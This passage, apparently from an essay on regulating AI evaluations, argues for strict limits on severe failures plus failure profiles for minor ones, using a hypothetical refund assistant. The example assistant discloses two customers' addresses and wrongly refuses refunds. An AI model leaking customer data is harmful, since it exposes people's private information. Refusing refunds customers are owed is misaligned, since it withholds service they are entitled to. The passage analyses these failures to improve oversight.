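The refund assistant shows why a regulator would want both. It would meet a pass mark of 85% on the average of the variants even though it revealed two customers' addresses. A profile would report those disclosures but wouldn't stop the shop from using the assistant. A better rule would set strict limits for a few severe failures before the test and require a profile for everything else. The limits need large samples. For example, supporting a limit of one disclosure in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000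 answers without a single disclosure. For less serious errors, such as a wrongly refused refund that staff can correct the next day, a profile is enough, because the acceptable rate depends on how many staff the shop has to correct them.
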